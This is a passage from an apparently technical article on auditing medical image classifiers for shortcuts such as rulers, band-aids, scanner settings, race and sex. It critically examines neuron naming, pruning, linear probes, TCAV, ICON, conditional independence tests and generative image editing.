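The list of legitimate concepts follows the ABCDE rule, which dermatologists use to spot melanoma by its asymmetry, border, colour, diameter and evolution. It includes "ragged border" and "blue-white veil", as well as signs of benign moles and other skin diseases. It also includes "changing" and "growing", although nobody can see either in a single photograph. The list of artifacts has about two dozen phrases for rulers, band-aids, ink, hair, dark corners and reddened skin, but none for the make of camera or the patient's sex, so no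 neuron could be named after either.

Each neuron gets two alignment scores, one for the closest legitimate phrase and one for the closest artifact. In the table above, neuron A would count as legitimate, B as an artifact and C as possibly both, while D would need a closer look. The alignment scores describe only what a neuron responds to. To estimate how much the neuron contributes to the network's output, the researchers used Concept Relevance Propagation, which starts from the network's score for a class and works backwards layer by layer, dividing that score among the neurons that contributed to it. They recorded each neuron's highest relevance for each class across the test images.

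Neuron 403 responded to a measurement scale bar, neuron 508 to blue band-aids and neuron 272 to red skin. The band-aid and red-skin concepts were highly relevant to the "other" class, while the scale bar was slightly more relevant to melanoma. This result is useful to an auditor looking for shortcuts because it links three artifacts to specific neurons and to the predictions they favoured, without requiring annotated rulers.

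### What pruning left behind

The researchers then tried to repair the classifier by deleting the 40 neurons they had linked to artifacts, about 8% of the layer, without retraining the rest. As an alternative, they retrained the classifier after discarding photographs that contained artifacts and pasting artifacts at random onto others, so that the artifacts no longer helped to predict the diagnosis. Both repairs improved accuracy on photographs without artifacts, with accuracy on melanomas rising from 71.4% to 72.8%.

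Dreyer and colleagues also added each artifact to clean photographs. They overlaid rulers and band-aids cut from real images, and imitated red skin by blending 30% of a uniform pink into the whole picture. The pruned classifier was only slightly less sensitive to the artifacts than the original. When they added red, its accuracy on images without melanoma still fell by more than 20%. An auditor who skipped this test might wrongly report that the pruned classifier no longer used rulers, band-aids or red skin. Only retraining greatly reduced the effect of all three artifacts.

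In a VGG-16, all information from the image passes through this layer before it reaches the score, so the remaining effect must have come through the 472 neurons that the researchers had not linked to an artifact.

Some of these neurons may respond to red skin but have no name, or have a name that doesn't mention it. Others may respond to several concepts. Suppose a neuron outputs 2 for a cherry angioma, a harmless red growth, and 1 for red skin. If there are enough angiomas among the audit images, the 20 images that activate the neuron most will all show them, and the neuron will be named "cherry angioma". The name is correct, but deleting every neuron named after red skin will leave this one in place.

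SemanticLens measures whether a neuron responds to several concepts by dividing its top images into two groups, averaging each group and subtracting the cosine similarity of the two averages from 1. A neuron whose top images are half rulers and half hairs would get a high value. The angioma neuron would get a value near zero, because none of its top images shows red skin without an angioma. An auditor would also have to examine images with moderate activations.

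The design of the network may also have made pruning less effective. In the ox experiment, a single neuron accounted for up to 60.8% of the relevance in the ResNet-50, but at most 8.0% in a VGG-16 trained on the same photographs. If the melanoma classifier spreads its evidence as widely as the VGG-16, deleting a few neurons will remove only part of it. Training methods can also make a concept harder to prune by giving the network spare neurons for it. Dreyer and colleagues found that dropout, which switches off random neurons during training to make a network more robust, increased the overlap between the concepts of different neurons in a VGG-13, though they caution that two neurons with similar concepts don't necessarily do the same job.

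A change in the mole's apparent colour, rather than missing names, might explain the red-skin result. The pink tint covered the mole as well as the skin around it, and a mole's colour is legitimate evidence. The list of legitimate concepts includes "red and blue color" and "milky-red globules". The direction of the effect supports this explanation. According to the relevance scores, red skin counted towards "other", so adding red should have made the classifier more likely to call a lesion "other". Instead, it called more of the "other" lesions melanoma, which the red-skin neurons can't account for.

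So the figure of 20% probably overstates how much the pruned classifier relies on red skin as such. Tinting only the skin around the mole would settle the question. The broader result is more secure, because the pruned classifier also remained sensitive to rulers and band-aids, which the researchers didn't spread over the whole photograph. Deleting every neuron with an artifact's name did not remove the artifact's effect, and for the same reason, finding no neuron with an artifact's name doesn't show that there is no effect. (Other removal methods don't depend on individual neurons at all.)

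### Features that nobody tried to name

Sometimes a feature has no name only because no one has examined it. In *Glyph*, Holland, Kumar and colleagues (2026) searched for early signs of disease in data from patients who had abdominal CT scans. They trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of three large models, one each for the scans, the radiologists' reports and the laboratory results. The autoencoders produced 4,285 features, and the researchers kept 397 (9.3%).

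The other 3,888 features are not necessarily meaningless, because the researchers didn't select features for being interpretable. They tested each one for a link with each of 141 diseases that patients developed one to four years after the scan. With 604,185 combinations to test, they required a *p*-value below about 8 in 100 million. They kept a feature if it passed for at least one disease, and tried to name only those to limit the cost of running a language model. The other 3,888 didn't pass for any disease, and nobody tried to find out what they represent.

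This filter makes sense in a search for warning signs, but it would be dangerous in an audit for shortcuts. A rare feature will seldom reach such a strict threshold, even if its effect on the patients who have it is large. The researchers also kept only features associated with a higher risk of disease. A similar filter on the melanoma classifier would have discarded band-aids, which counted towards "other" and so lowered the melanoma score.

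Many names failed even among the 397. To name a feature, the researchers gave a language model the records of 20 patients in whom it was highly active and 20 in whom it was inactive, and asked for a one-sentence description. They then mixed the records of 40 new patients, half of them with the feature, and asked the model to sort them using only the description. A name passed if the model sorted at least 75% correctly. The test is sensible, though a name can pass even if the model missorts ten of the 40 patients. Names passed for 88.6% of the features from radiology reports but only 52.5% of those from the scans.

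The researchers tested the names for scan features against the written reports, so names for features that radiologists don't usually mention would tend to fail. One such feature, I76, predicted later sepsis. When radiologists looked at the scans, they saw severely distended, fluid-filled loops of bowel. Clinicians could therefore name a feature that the automated method had missed. Radiology reports also rarely mention the make of scanner, so the automated method would be unlikely to name a feature that represents it.

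Another scan feature, I87, still has no satisfactory name. It predicted 96 of the 141 diseases, more than any other feature, and 93 of these links reappeared at a second hospital. After the researchers adjusted for age, sex, smoking and other features, 52 links remained. They traced the feature to the liver, spleen, duodenum and nearby veins by covering small cubes of 15 scans. It often occurred in patients whose gallbladder had been removed, but this didn't explain its links to disease. The researchers call it an "uncharacterized hepatobiliary pattern" and think it may be a previously unrecognised sign of disease.

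In *Glyph*, Holland and colleagues measured which features are associated with later disease. They didn't audit a classifier, and one built on the same activations might ignore I87. But training favors using whatever predicts the label, and I87 predicts more diseases than any named feature, so an auditor can't assume that unnamed features are unimportant.

### Names that are wrong

A wrong name can do more harm than a missing one. An auditor has reason to look closely at an unnamed neuron, but will probably move on from one labeled "regular border" even if it actually responds to rulers.

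Salahuddin and colleagues found wrong names by having a radiologist check them. The five best names for one neuron all contained the word "calcification", and its top images did show calcium deposits. The radiologist confirmed three, but "secretory calcification" did not match anything in the images, and recognising a "stable calcification" requires an earlier mammogram for comparison. Another neuron responded to breast implants, and its names included "peri-implant fluid", which mammograms can't show. The researchers suspect that the naming model reacts to one keyword and ignores the rest of the phrase. If so, a name can be roughly right about the subject but wrong about the detail that decides whether a finding is benign or suspicious.

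SIEVE, a method from Ji and colleagues, tests the names proposed for a neuron. The researchers take the images that activate the neuron most strongly, group them by similarity, and use an image-text model to propose names for each group. An image generator then creates new pictures from each name alone, and the researchers count how many activate the neuron more strongly than 99% of ordinary images do. For one neuron in a ResNet-18, 98% of the pictures generated from "curly dense coat" passed this threshold, so the researchers accepted the name. The name "small round beards" also came from the neuron's top images, but they rejected it because only 26% of its pictures passed.

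For a ResNet-50, on average only 45.0% of the pictures generated from Network Dissection's names activated the neuron strongly, compared with 57.9% for CLIP-Dissect's names. SIEVE reached 86.3%, but this comparison is unfair because the researchers first discarded names with below-average rates, which raises the average. Without this checking step, SIEVE's rate was 72.9%. This is still higher than the older methods' rates, and the difference is probably a fairer measure of the improvement.

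The test works less well on unfamiliar kinds of image. SIEVE's rate was 75.5% on a network trained on satellite pictures, compared with 84.4% on a network for everyday scenes. Ji and colleagues attribute this to generated pictures that don't look much like real satellite images. Medical images may pose the same problem. Dreyer and colleagues edited real skin photographs because they had no suitable generator for skin lesions. A hospital could similarly paste real rulers into photographs and check whether the "ruler" neuron responds.

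Passing the test shows that the named concept activates the neuron, but other concepts may activate it too. For example, the angioma neuron would pass when tested on pictures of angiomas, but it would also respond to red skin.

SIEVE also skips neurons that seem to have no clear preference. It divides the 99th percentile of a neuron's activations by the median and keeps the neuron only if the ratio is above a threshold, which was 10 in the main experiments. Suppose a neuron outputs 5 on most photographs and 6 on the 5% that come from one camera. Its ratio is 1.2, so SIEVE would skip it. But if its output weight is 4, the camera raises the score by 4, which can reverse a diagnosis. Skipping such neurons gives a cleaner list of names, but an auditor checking that a concept is absent should count every skipped neuron, and every neuron whose names failed, as unnamed.

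### What an auditor can report

If none of the names is "ruler", the auditor can report that no named feature in this layer matched a ruler, using this list of phrases, this threshold and these images. That is a statement about the names. To say anything about the classifier, the auditor also has to report how much of the score depends on features without a reliable name. (ICON, the method of Rane and colleagues, gives a comparable figure for the share of a layer's activations that its list of concepts leaves unexplained.)

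In the last layer before the score, an auditor can turn this into a limit. The score there is a weighted sum of activations, so a concept that acts only through the unnamed neurons can change it by at most

Σₖ |*wₖ*| × *rₖ*,

where the sum runs over the unnamed neurons, *wₖ* is the output weight of neuron *k*, and *rₖ* is the difference between its highest and lowest activation. Three unnamed neurons, each with a weight of 0.1 and a range of 2, can change the score by no more than 0.6. If the hospital's tolerance margin is 1, the auditor can leave them unnamed. With 100 such neurons the limit is 20, which is useless, even though the real effect of any one concept is probably far smaller.

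The limit also depends on two assumptions that are hard to check. The first is that every neuron stays within the range recorded on the audit images, but a ruler that appears in none of those images could push a neuron beyond it. The second is that the named neurons respond only to what their names describe, which the pruning experiment gives good reason to doubt. An auditor who can't defend both assumptions should say that the classifier's reliance on rulers is unknown, however many of its neurons have names.

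## Testing a named concept in the network's activations

An auditor who suspects that a classifier uses rulers can test for them directly, without waiting for a discovery method to produce a ruler cluster. The auditor collects photographs with and without rulers, records the network's activations for each, and tests those activations for the concept. This guarantees that the audit images contain rulers, and nobody has to interpret a cluster. But someone has to label the images, and the results cover only the concepts on the auditor's list.

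### Linear probes

The simplest test is a linear probe. For an image *x* with activations *a*(*x*), it estimates the probability that the concept is present as

*p*(*x*) = σ(*w* · *a*(*x*) + *b*), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᶻ).

The list *w* has one weight per neuron and *b* is a constant. The auditor chooses both to fit a set of labelled images, then measures the probe's accuracy on other images, often as an AUC. With *w* = (2, −1) and *b* = −1, the probe gives a photograph with activations (2, 1) a probability of σ(2), or about 88%, of showing a ruler. For a continuous concept such as age, the auditor uses linear regression instead.

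### Race and sex in chest X-rays

The best-known results of this kind concern race. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images, a task radiologists are not known to be able to do. On X-rays the AUC was between 0.91 and 0.99, even when the images came from hospitals that had supplied no training data. The variables behind simple explanations predicted race much less accurately, with an AUC of 0.55 for body mass index alone and at most 0.65 for age, sex, disease and body size combined.

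The researchers couldn't trace the information about race to any particular part of the image. In most cases, the networks performed almost as well with only a ninth of the X-ray. They also recognised race in images so heavily filtered that the radiologists on the team couldn't tell they were X-rays. An audit that looks for a cluster of pixels would therefore be unlikely to find race.

Since these networks were trained to predict race, their success shows only that the images contain information about race. Gichoya and colleagues also wrote that AI models appear to use this ability in ways that produce different health outcomes for different racial groups. They based this claim on disparities that others had reported, and their own experiments did not test whether a disease classifier uses race.

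However, they had applied a probe to a disease classifier by keeping its weights fixed, replacing its last layer and training only the new layer to predict race. In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (2023), Glocker, Jones and colleagues examined what this test can establish. The preprint, *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection* (2021), gives the following AUCs for probes trained on four networks.

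| Network that the probe examined | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease classifier trained on all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Disease classifier trained only on White patients | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Network trained on everyday photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Untrained network with random weights | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The network trained on everyday photographs can't have learned to use race in diagnosis, because its training included no X-rays. But probes predicted race from its activations as accurately as from those of the disease classifiers. Results for sex were similar, with AUCs above 0.90 for all the trained networks. These controls confirm that a successful probe is weak evidence that a network uses the concept.

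A classifier can ignore race even if its score depends on the same neurons as a probe that recovers race. Suppose two neurons have activations *a*₁ and *a*₂, the disease score is *a*₁ + *a*₂, and the probe recovers race from *a*₁ − *a*₂. Both calculations use both neurons, but if the sum and the difference are unrelated, a patient's race doesn't help predict the score. Glocker and colleagues consider such a classifier potentially safe, unlike one in which the two results are related.

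To find out which kind they had, the researchers trained another network to predict disease, race and sex together. It detected disease about as well as before. The first principal component of its activations mostly reflected sex, the second mostly reflected disease, and the third and fourth mostly reflected race. Since principal components are at right angles to one another, this suggests that the disease score makes little use of race or sex. The researchers saw no obvious pattern for race or sex in the leading components of the ordinary disease classifier. But its scores for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) still differed somewhat for Black patients after the groups were matched for age and disease prevalence. The researchers found no strong evidence that the classifiers used race, but warned that their method could miss weak relationships.

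Such encoding is common. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024) reports that classifiers for chest X-rays, retinal photographs and skin images all encode demographic attributes. A probe can also succeed by recovering something correlated with the named concept. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (2022) found that networks predicted age and sex well from heart ultrasound videos, but that their weaker predictions of race seemed to come from known confounders.

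In a larger study, *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried to measure use as well as encoding. They worked with 230,697 X-rays and six large networks that others had trained for general use. They fitted a linear classifier to each network's activations to detect ten findings, such as pneumonia. Then they subtracted the part of the activations that a linear regression could predict from a patient characteristic, refitted the classifier and measured how far its AUC fell.

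| Characteristic | AUC of a linear probe | Average fall in AUC after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | Less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

AUC fell most for the characteristic that a probe recovered least well. The strength of a characteristic's association with the finding in the data predicted the fall in AUC much better than how well a probe could recover the characteristic.

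These small numbers show that a linear classifier can do almost as well without information about sex and race, not that the original classifiers ignored it. The researchers fitted a new classifier after each removal, and it could compensate by giving more weight to other activations. A classifier that relied on race could therefore pass the same test if something else in the activations predicted the finding equally well.

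### When a probe fails

A linear probe can miss a concept that the activations encode in a more complicated way, so a low AUC does not rule out that the network uses the concept. Glocker and colleagues go too far in treating a low AUC as conclusive, comparing their test to a diagnostic test with 100% sensitivity.

The X-ray study subtracted the linear part of sex and race, which should leave a linear probe with almost nothing to find. A small neural network could still recover sex from what remained with an AUC of 0.97, and race with an AUC of 0.91, so an auditor with only a linear probe would have wrongly reported that sex was gone.

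A concept that no linear probe can recover can also change the score. Suppose two neurons each output 1 on half the images from each scanner and 0 on the rest. Their outputs always match on images from scanner A and always differ on images from scanner B. Every linear probe for the scanner then has an AUC of exactly 0.5.

Now suppose the score is four times the first neuron's activation, and moving a patient from scanner B to scanner A changes only that neuron. For half the patients, the activations go from (0, 1) to (1, 1), and the score rises by 4. For the other half, they go from (1, 0) to (0, 0), and the score falls by 4. The scanner changes every patient's score, but the average score is the same for both scanners.

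An auditor could train a more flexible probe, which would find the scanner easily here, but flexible probes need more labelled images.

### TCAV

TCAV adds the network's calculation to the probe. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) start with a set of images that show the concept, sometimes as few as 30, and a set of random images. They train a linear classifier to separate the two sets by their activations, then scale its weight vector to length 1. The result, *v*, is the concept activation vector, the direction in which activations move as the concept becomes more evident.

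If *h* is the calculation that turns activations into the score for a class, the sensitivity of image *x* to the concept is

*S*(*x*) = ∇*h*(*a*(*x*)) · *v*,

where the gradient ∇*h* lists how fast the score changes with each activation. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which *S*(*x*) is positive. For example, let *v* = (0.6, 0.8). An image with gradient (2, −1) has a sensitivity of 0.4 and counts as positive, while one with gradient (1, −1) has a sensitivity of −0.2 and doesn't.

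Any set of images, even a meaningless one, produces a vector. To guard against this, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues typically repeat the calculation 500 times with different random images. They accept a concept only if its average TCAV score differs significantly from 0.5.

A TCAV score near 0.5 is weak evidence that the network does not rely on the concept. If rulers raise the melanoma score for half the images and lower it for the other half, the TCAV score is 0.5, just as it would be for an irrelevant concept. TCAV also ignores the size of the effect, so a direction that barely changes the melanoma score can get the same TCAV score as one that reverses diagnoses. In the last layer before the melanoma score, the gradient is the same for every image because the melanoma score is a weighted sum of that layer's activations. Each run there must therefore give a TCAV score of exactly 0 or 1.

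The vector may also represent more than the named concept. When Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues ranked pictures of stripes by their similarity to a "CEO" vector, the top three were pinstripes, probably because CEOs wear suits. Rane and colleagues describe a similar case in photographs of celebrities, where the vectors for "beard" and "necktie" point in nearly the same direction because beards and neckties appear almost only in pictures of men. Testing such concepts one at a time can't separate their effects.

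### How ICON divides up a layer

ICON, the method of Rane and colleagues, tests all the concepts together by estimating how much of the variation in a layer's activations each concept accounts for, given the others. The audit images must be labeled for every concept and for the outcome, such as the diagnosis. Including the outcome matters because a good classifier's activations will be related to everything that accompanies the disease. ICON first rescales each concept, the outcome and each neuron's activation to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

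The next step is partial least squares, a standard method for relating two large sets of variables. It looks for a weighted sum of the activations and a weighted sum of the concepts that vary together as much as possible:

maximise Cov(Σⱼ *uⱼaⱼ*, Σₖ *vₖcₖ*), with *u* and *v* of length 1.

Here *aⱼ* is the activation of neuron *j*, and *cₖ* is concept *k* or the outcome. ICON then subtracts from the activations everything their weighted sum accounts for, does the same for the concepts, and computes another pair of sums from what remains. It stops when a new pair would add less than 1% of the total squared covariance.

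Each weighted sum of concepts can include several correlated ones, so ICON has to divide the credit. It ranks the concepts by their squared weights *vₖ*² and enters them one at a time into a regression that predicts the weighted sum of activations. Each concept gets credit only for what it adds to the concepts before it. Statisticians call this a Type I, or sequential, sum of squares. The importance of concept *k* is

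*I*ₖ = Σᵢ ‖*γᵢ*‖² × *Δᵢₖ* / Var(*A*),

where *Δᵢₖ* is the variance that concept *k* adds in pair *i*, ‖*γᵢ*‖² converts it into variance across all the neurons, and Var(*A*) is the layer's total variance. Whatever is left, 1 − Σₖ *I*ₖ, is the unexplained share.

The rule for dividing credit favours the stronger concept, so it can hide a weaker one. For example, suppose a melanoma score equals 0.4*m* + 0.2*r* plus unrelated influences, where *m* is the diagnosis, standing in for the visible signs of melanoma, and *r* is the presence of a ruler. The score, *m* and *r* each have a variance of 1, and the correlation between *m* and *r* is 0.9.

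The score correlates at 0.58 with the diagnosis and 0.56 with the ruler, so the diagnosis enters first and is credited with 0.58², or 33.6%, of the variance. The ruler is credited only with what it adds, 0.2² × (1 − 0.9²), or 0.8%. If the ruler had entered first, it would have been credited with 31.4%. Yet the ruler's effect on the score is half that of the diagnosis. If half the photographs contain a ruler, adding one to a photograph raises the score by 0.4 standard deviations.

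Rane and colleagues chose the rule to avoid blaming concepts that are merely correlated with something important. It suits an auditor looking for concepts to investigate, but not one who wants to clear a concept, because it can understate the network's reliance on that concept. The auditor can address this by reporting the ruler's share under both orders, or by choosing audit images in which rulers and melanoma are unrelated. On such images, the ruler's share for the same classifier would be about 5%.

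### Simulated images and a planted artifact

To test ICON against known answers, Rane and colleagues generated small artificial images and a pool of 100 candidate concepts. Only 15 affected the images. Two of the 15 also affected the label, so a network could use them as shortcuts. The other 85 did not affect the images, though many were correlated with concepts that did. They trained 90 networks and measured the true importance of each concept in each layer by varying it in the simulation. They then gave ICON and seven other methods 500 images and 30 of the concepts.

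The error in the table is the share of total importance that a method assigned to the wrong concepts.

| Layer | ICON | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Two layers before the score | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| One layer before the score | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| The score itself | 0.15 | 0.14 |

ICON's main advantage was that it assigned little importance to irrelevant concepts. When the correlation between these concepts and the real influences rose from 0 to 0.6, the importance assigned to them grew by a factor of 8 to 12 with linear probes, but by a factor of at most 1.2 with ICON. ICON's error of 0.34 is still large, though, and part of the other methods' error arises because probe and TCAV scores aren't shares of variance.

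The simulation also shows why the choice of layer matters. Thirteen of the concepts were visible in the images but irrelevant to the label. They accounted for 72% to 84% of the true importance two layers before the score, but only 1% to 2% at the score itself.

In the second experiment, Rane and colleagues trained ten skin-cancer networks, inserting the artificial microscope artifact into anywhere from 0% to 90% of the melanoma images. The shortcut accounted for 0.2 percentage points of accuracy when 10% of those images had the artifact and 7.0 points when 90% did. The artifact's share of the importance that ICON assigned at the score rose from about 0% to 43%.

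The test most relevant to a claim of absence used the clean network, which had never been trained on the artifact. ICON attributed less than 1% of the importance in the last two layers to the artifact with all nine sets of audit images, even when the artifact almost perfectly marked the melanomas. The researchers also took the network trained with the artifact in 40% of melanoma images and tested it for a timestamp that was absent from every network's training images. ICON's result again stayed below 1%, while TCAV's ranged from 0.5% to 11% depending on the audit images.

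These percentages leave out the unexplained share, which was about 80% or more in every hidden layer and about 55% at the clean network's score. Rane and colleagues also assumed that the clean network's reliance was zero because its training data didn't contain the artifact. That assumption is reasonable for testing whether the network had learned a shortcut, but a network can react to something that was absent from its training data. The experiment didn't measure whether adding the artifact to an image changed the clean network's score.

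Like a completeness score, a share of variance is an average over images. If the logit's total variance is 4, a concept that occurs in 0.1% of images and adds 4 to the logit each time accounts for only 0.4% of that variance. A hospital therefore can't treat "under 1%" as a tolerance margin for individual patients.

### Binge drinking and sex

Rane and colleagues then applied ICON to brain scans from UK Biobank, a large British health study, where nobody knew the right answer in advance. One network classified middle-aged and older people by whether they binge drink at least weekly or never do. Its accuracy was 60.0%, compared with 50% for guessing.

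ICON attributed the score mainly to sex. Once it had accounted for sex, binge drinking explained almost nothing more. A linear probe also ranked sex highly, but it gave importance to binge drinking, body mass index and past addiction too, so it didn't show whether the network had found real signs of drinking.

The researchers trained the network again on a sample of similar size in which sex and binge drinking were unrelated, and accuracy fell to 53.3%. In the original sample, the correlation between sex and binge drinking was about 0.23. If both sexes and both outcomes were about equally common, guessing from sex alone would be right (1 + 0.23)/2 = 61.5% of the time. Recognising sex could therefore account for all of the first network's accuracy, which supports the researchers' interpretation.

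The retrained network is a different classifier, so its lower accuracy doesn't directly prove what the first one relied on. But together with ICON's result and the calculation, it is convincing evidence that the first network used sex as a shortcut. The remaining 3.3 points above chance could come from a weak signal from drinking or from some other concept.

### A claim of absence examined closely

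The other network predicted a person's age from a brain scan, with an average error of 2.89 years. Researchers use the difference between predicted and actual age, the brain-age gap, as a possible sign of accelerated ageing. The gap would be misleading if the network used scanner settings or social circumstances.

With 30 concepts and age itself as the outcome, ICON attributed about 77% of the variance in the predictions to age and less than 1% to the other concepts. About 22% remained unexplained. Rane and colleagues concluded that none of the concepts they had supplied was a substantial shortcut.

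They checked this in two ways, using the five concepts other than age that ICON ranked highest and the five that the probe ranked highest. Two concepts were on both lists, so there were eight in total.

| Concept | ICON share | Probe score | Change in error (years) | *p*-value, conditional independence test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of scan | 0.4% | 0.001 | Not possible | < 0.001 |
| Reaction time | 0.1% | 0.082 | +0.010 | < 0.001 |
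| Frequency of alcohol use | 0.1% | 0.007 | −0.031 | < 0.001 |
| Scanner table position | 0.1% | 0.000 | −0.069 | 0.48 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 0.1% | 0.072 | +0.038 | 0.0065 |
| Household income | 0.0% | 0.072 | +0.024 | 0.011 |
| Sex | 0.0% | 0.108 | −0.002 | 0.44 |
| Employment status | 0.0% | 0.360 | Not possible | 0.15 |

The probe scores high for employment status because retired people are older, so a person's predicted age is a good clue to whether they have retired. The probe would score high even on a perfect age predictor that used only the brain.

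To measure the change in error, the researchers built two sets of scans for each concept, with the same age distribution. One set kept the concept's natural correlation with age, and the other removed it. If the network used the concept as a proxy for age, its error should be larger in the second set. They found no significant change for any of the six concepts they could test. The largest average difference was 0.069 years, or about 25 days.

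They couldn't build such sets for the date of the scan or employment status because some age groups lacked people in some categories. The youngest group, for example, had no retired people. They therefore didn't test these two concepts, which were ICON's top concept after age and the probe's top concept.

The comparison can also miss a concept that affects predictions without serving as a proxy for age. Suppose a certain table position adds half a year to the predicted age of everyone scanned in it. These people appear in both sets, so the average error could be about the same in each, even though their brain-age gaps would all be wrong by half a year.

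Age can't account for differences in the predictions between people of the same age, which researchers want to interpret as the brain-age gap. Of the 23 percentage points that ICON didn't attribute to age, the other concepts explained less than one, leaving 22% unexplained. So the audit supports the narrow claim that the listed concepts have little linear association with the predictions beyond age, but it leaves almost all of the gap unaccounted for.

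Rane and colleagues acknowledge that the unexplained share could come from concepts missing from the list or from listed concepts with a nonlinear effect, and that ICON can't distinguish between these. It also can't identify a missing concept. Because ICON measures associations without changing anything, they recommend following it with other tests, as they did in their study.

### Conditional independence tests

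The last column of the table comes from a more sensitive test, the generalised covariance measure, which Shah and Peters (2018) introduced in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*. The test's null hypothesis is that the prediction is unrelated to the concept among people with the same age and the same values of the other seven concepts.

The method uses two regressions. One predicts the network's output from age and the other seven concepts, and the other predicts the concept from the same variables. For each person, the researcher multiplies the errors of the two regressions to get *Rᵢ*. The test statistic for *n* people is

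*T* = √*n* × mean(*R*) / standard deviation(*R*).

If the null hypothesis is true and the regressions are good, *T* approximately follows a standard normal distribution in large samples. For example, if four people have prediction errors of +2, −1, +1 and −2 years, and concept errors of +1, 0, 0 and −1, the products are 2, 0, 0 and 2. Their mean and standard deviation are both 1, so *T* = 2. In a large sample, a value of 2 is just significant at the 5% level.

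Rane and colleagues ran the test on 3,738 people for each of five versions of the network. They counted a concept as significant only if its largest *p*-value was below 0.05/8, or 0.00625. Scan date, reaction time and alcohol use met this threshold. ICON also ranked these three concepts highest after age, which suggests that even the very small shares it assigns can reflect real dependencies.

This strict threshold reduces false alarms, but an auditor who wants to show that a network does not rely on a concept should worry more about missed dependencies. Blood pressure, at 0.0065, narrowly missed the threshold. An ordinary threshold of 0.05 would add blood pressure and household income, for a total of five dependencies out of eight, although ICON had given household income a share of 0.0%.

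A network that depends on a concept isn't necessarily taking a shortcut. Heavy drinking may change the brain, and a network that accurately measures those changes would predict a higher age for drinkers using only anatomy. Dependence on the scan date is more suspicious because it could reflect changes in the scanner, but people scanned in different years may also have differed in health.

The test can also miss real effects. Shah and Peters point out that it can detect a dependence only if the average product of the two errors is not zero. If a table position added a year to men's predictions and subtracted a year from women's, the products could cancel, and the test would miss the effect however many people took part.

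Other tests can detect some of these patterns, but Shah and Peters proved that no test can work without assumptions. Suppose a test has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm whenever conditional independence holds. If the variable being held fixed is continuous, like age, the test also has at most a 5% chance of detecting any real dependence, regardless of sample size.

The proof hides one variable inside another. Suppose the scan date affects the prediction among people of the same age. A second population could have almost identical data, except that the distant decimal places of each person's age encode the scan date. Someone aged 54.3 might be recorded as 54.3000002019. In this population the exact age determines the date, so the date adds no information once age is known, and conditional independence holds. But the two datasets are so similar that a test will almost always give the same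 result for both, so a test that detects the dependence in the first population will almost always report a false positive in the second.

A researcher can reasonably assume that real ages don't contain hidden dates, but some assumption of this kind is always needed. For the generalised covariance measure, the main assumption is that the regressions are accurate enough for the product of their mean squared errors to shrink faster than 1/*n*. If both regressions miss the same curved relationship with age, their errors will be correlated even when the network ignores the concept. The three dependencies found in the brain-age network could therefore be false positives if the regressions were not accurate enough.

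The theorem doesn't apply when the variable held fixed takes only a few values. An auditor who holds only the diagnosis fixed can compare scores with and without rulers among melanomas, then among benign moles. Cajas and colleagues also condition on the diagnosis, but they test activations rather than scores. They define a shortcut as any information about an attribute that the activations contain beyond what the diagnosis explains. By that definition, a classifier that encodes sex but doesn't use it has a shortcut. Three of the 13 detection methods they compared reported a shortcut in every artificial data set that contained none.

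Holding only the diagnosis fixed is rarely enough. Dermatologists may be more likely to place a ruler beside a large mole, and large melanomas may get higher scores for good medical reasons. The auditor then has to hold size fixed too. Because size is continuous, the result again depends on assumptions about how size affects both the score and the use of rulers.

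## Changing or removing the concept and bounding the effect

An auditor can avoid most assumptions about how dermatologists use rulers by adding or removing the ruler in one photograph and comparing the model's scores for the two versions. The difficulty is then making an edit that changes the whole concept and nothing else.

### Editing the image

Pasting a ruler beside a mole in a photo is easy, but adding fluid to a lung in an X-ray takes an image generator. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2026) edits a real chest X-ray to match a short prompt, such as "right upper lobe mass". The program adds random noise to the X-ray, then a network removes the noise step by step while steering the result towards the prompt. One setting controls how far the result can depart from the original.

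The researchers added each of eight findings to 100 normal X-rays, and two radiologists examined the 800 edited images. The radiologists judged 93% to be realistic. For six of the findings, they saw the finding specified in the prompt in 89% to 99% of cases. The rates were only 76% for emphysema and 70% for lung nodules, so the researchers dropped these two.

Cooke and colleagues then ran normal X-rays and their edited versions through four existing classifiers. Each edit raised the scores for findings it was not meant to add. For example, when the program added a lung mass, one classifier's scores for the other findings rose by 20 to 58 percentile points. They conclude that all four classifiers probably use one disease as a shortcut for another.

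Some edits changed more than the intended finding, so the edits don't support this for every pair of findings. The radiologists saw an enlarged heart in 92% of the X-rays edited to show edema (fluid in the lungs), and in 35% to 50% of those edited to show each of the other findings. A classifier that raises its score for an enlarged heart after such an edit may be correctly detecting one. The rise in hernia scores after adding edema is better evidence, because the radiologists rarely saw medically unrelated findings that the prompt hadn't mentioned. Also, because percentiles measure rank, a large rise in percentile can be a small change in probability if many normal X-rays have scores close to zero.

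Failed edits are a bigger concern for a claim of absence. Suppose a finding raises the score by 1.2 percentage points and the hospital's tolerance margin is 1 point. If the finding appears in only 76% of the edited images, the average change is 0.76 × 1.2 = 0.91 points, so the classifier passes. The auditor should therefore have clinicians check the edits and report the effect for the successful ones.

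Cooke and colleagues also warn that an edit may contain changes that a classifier can detect but people can't see. To estimate their effect, an auditor can run the editor with a prompt that asks for no new finding and measure how much the classifier's score changes. Confining the edit to an outlined region also helps, but someone must outline the region in every image.

### Hiding part of the image

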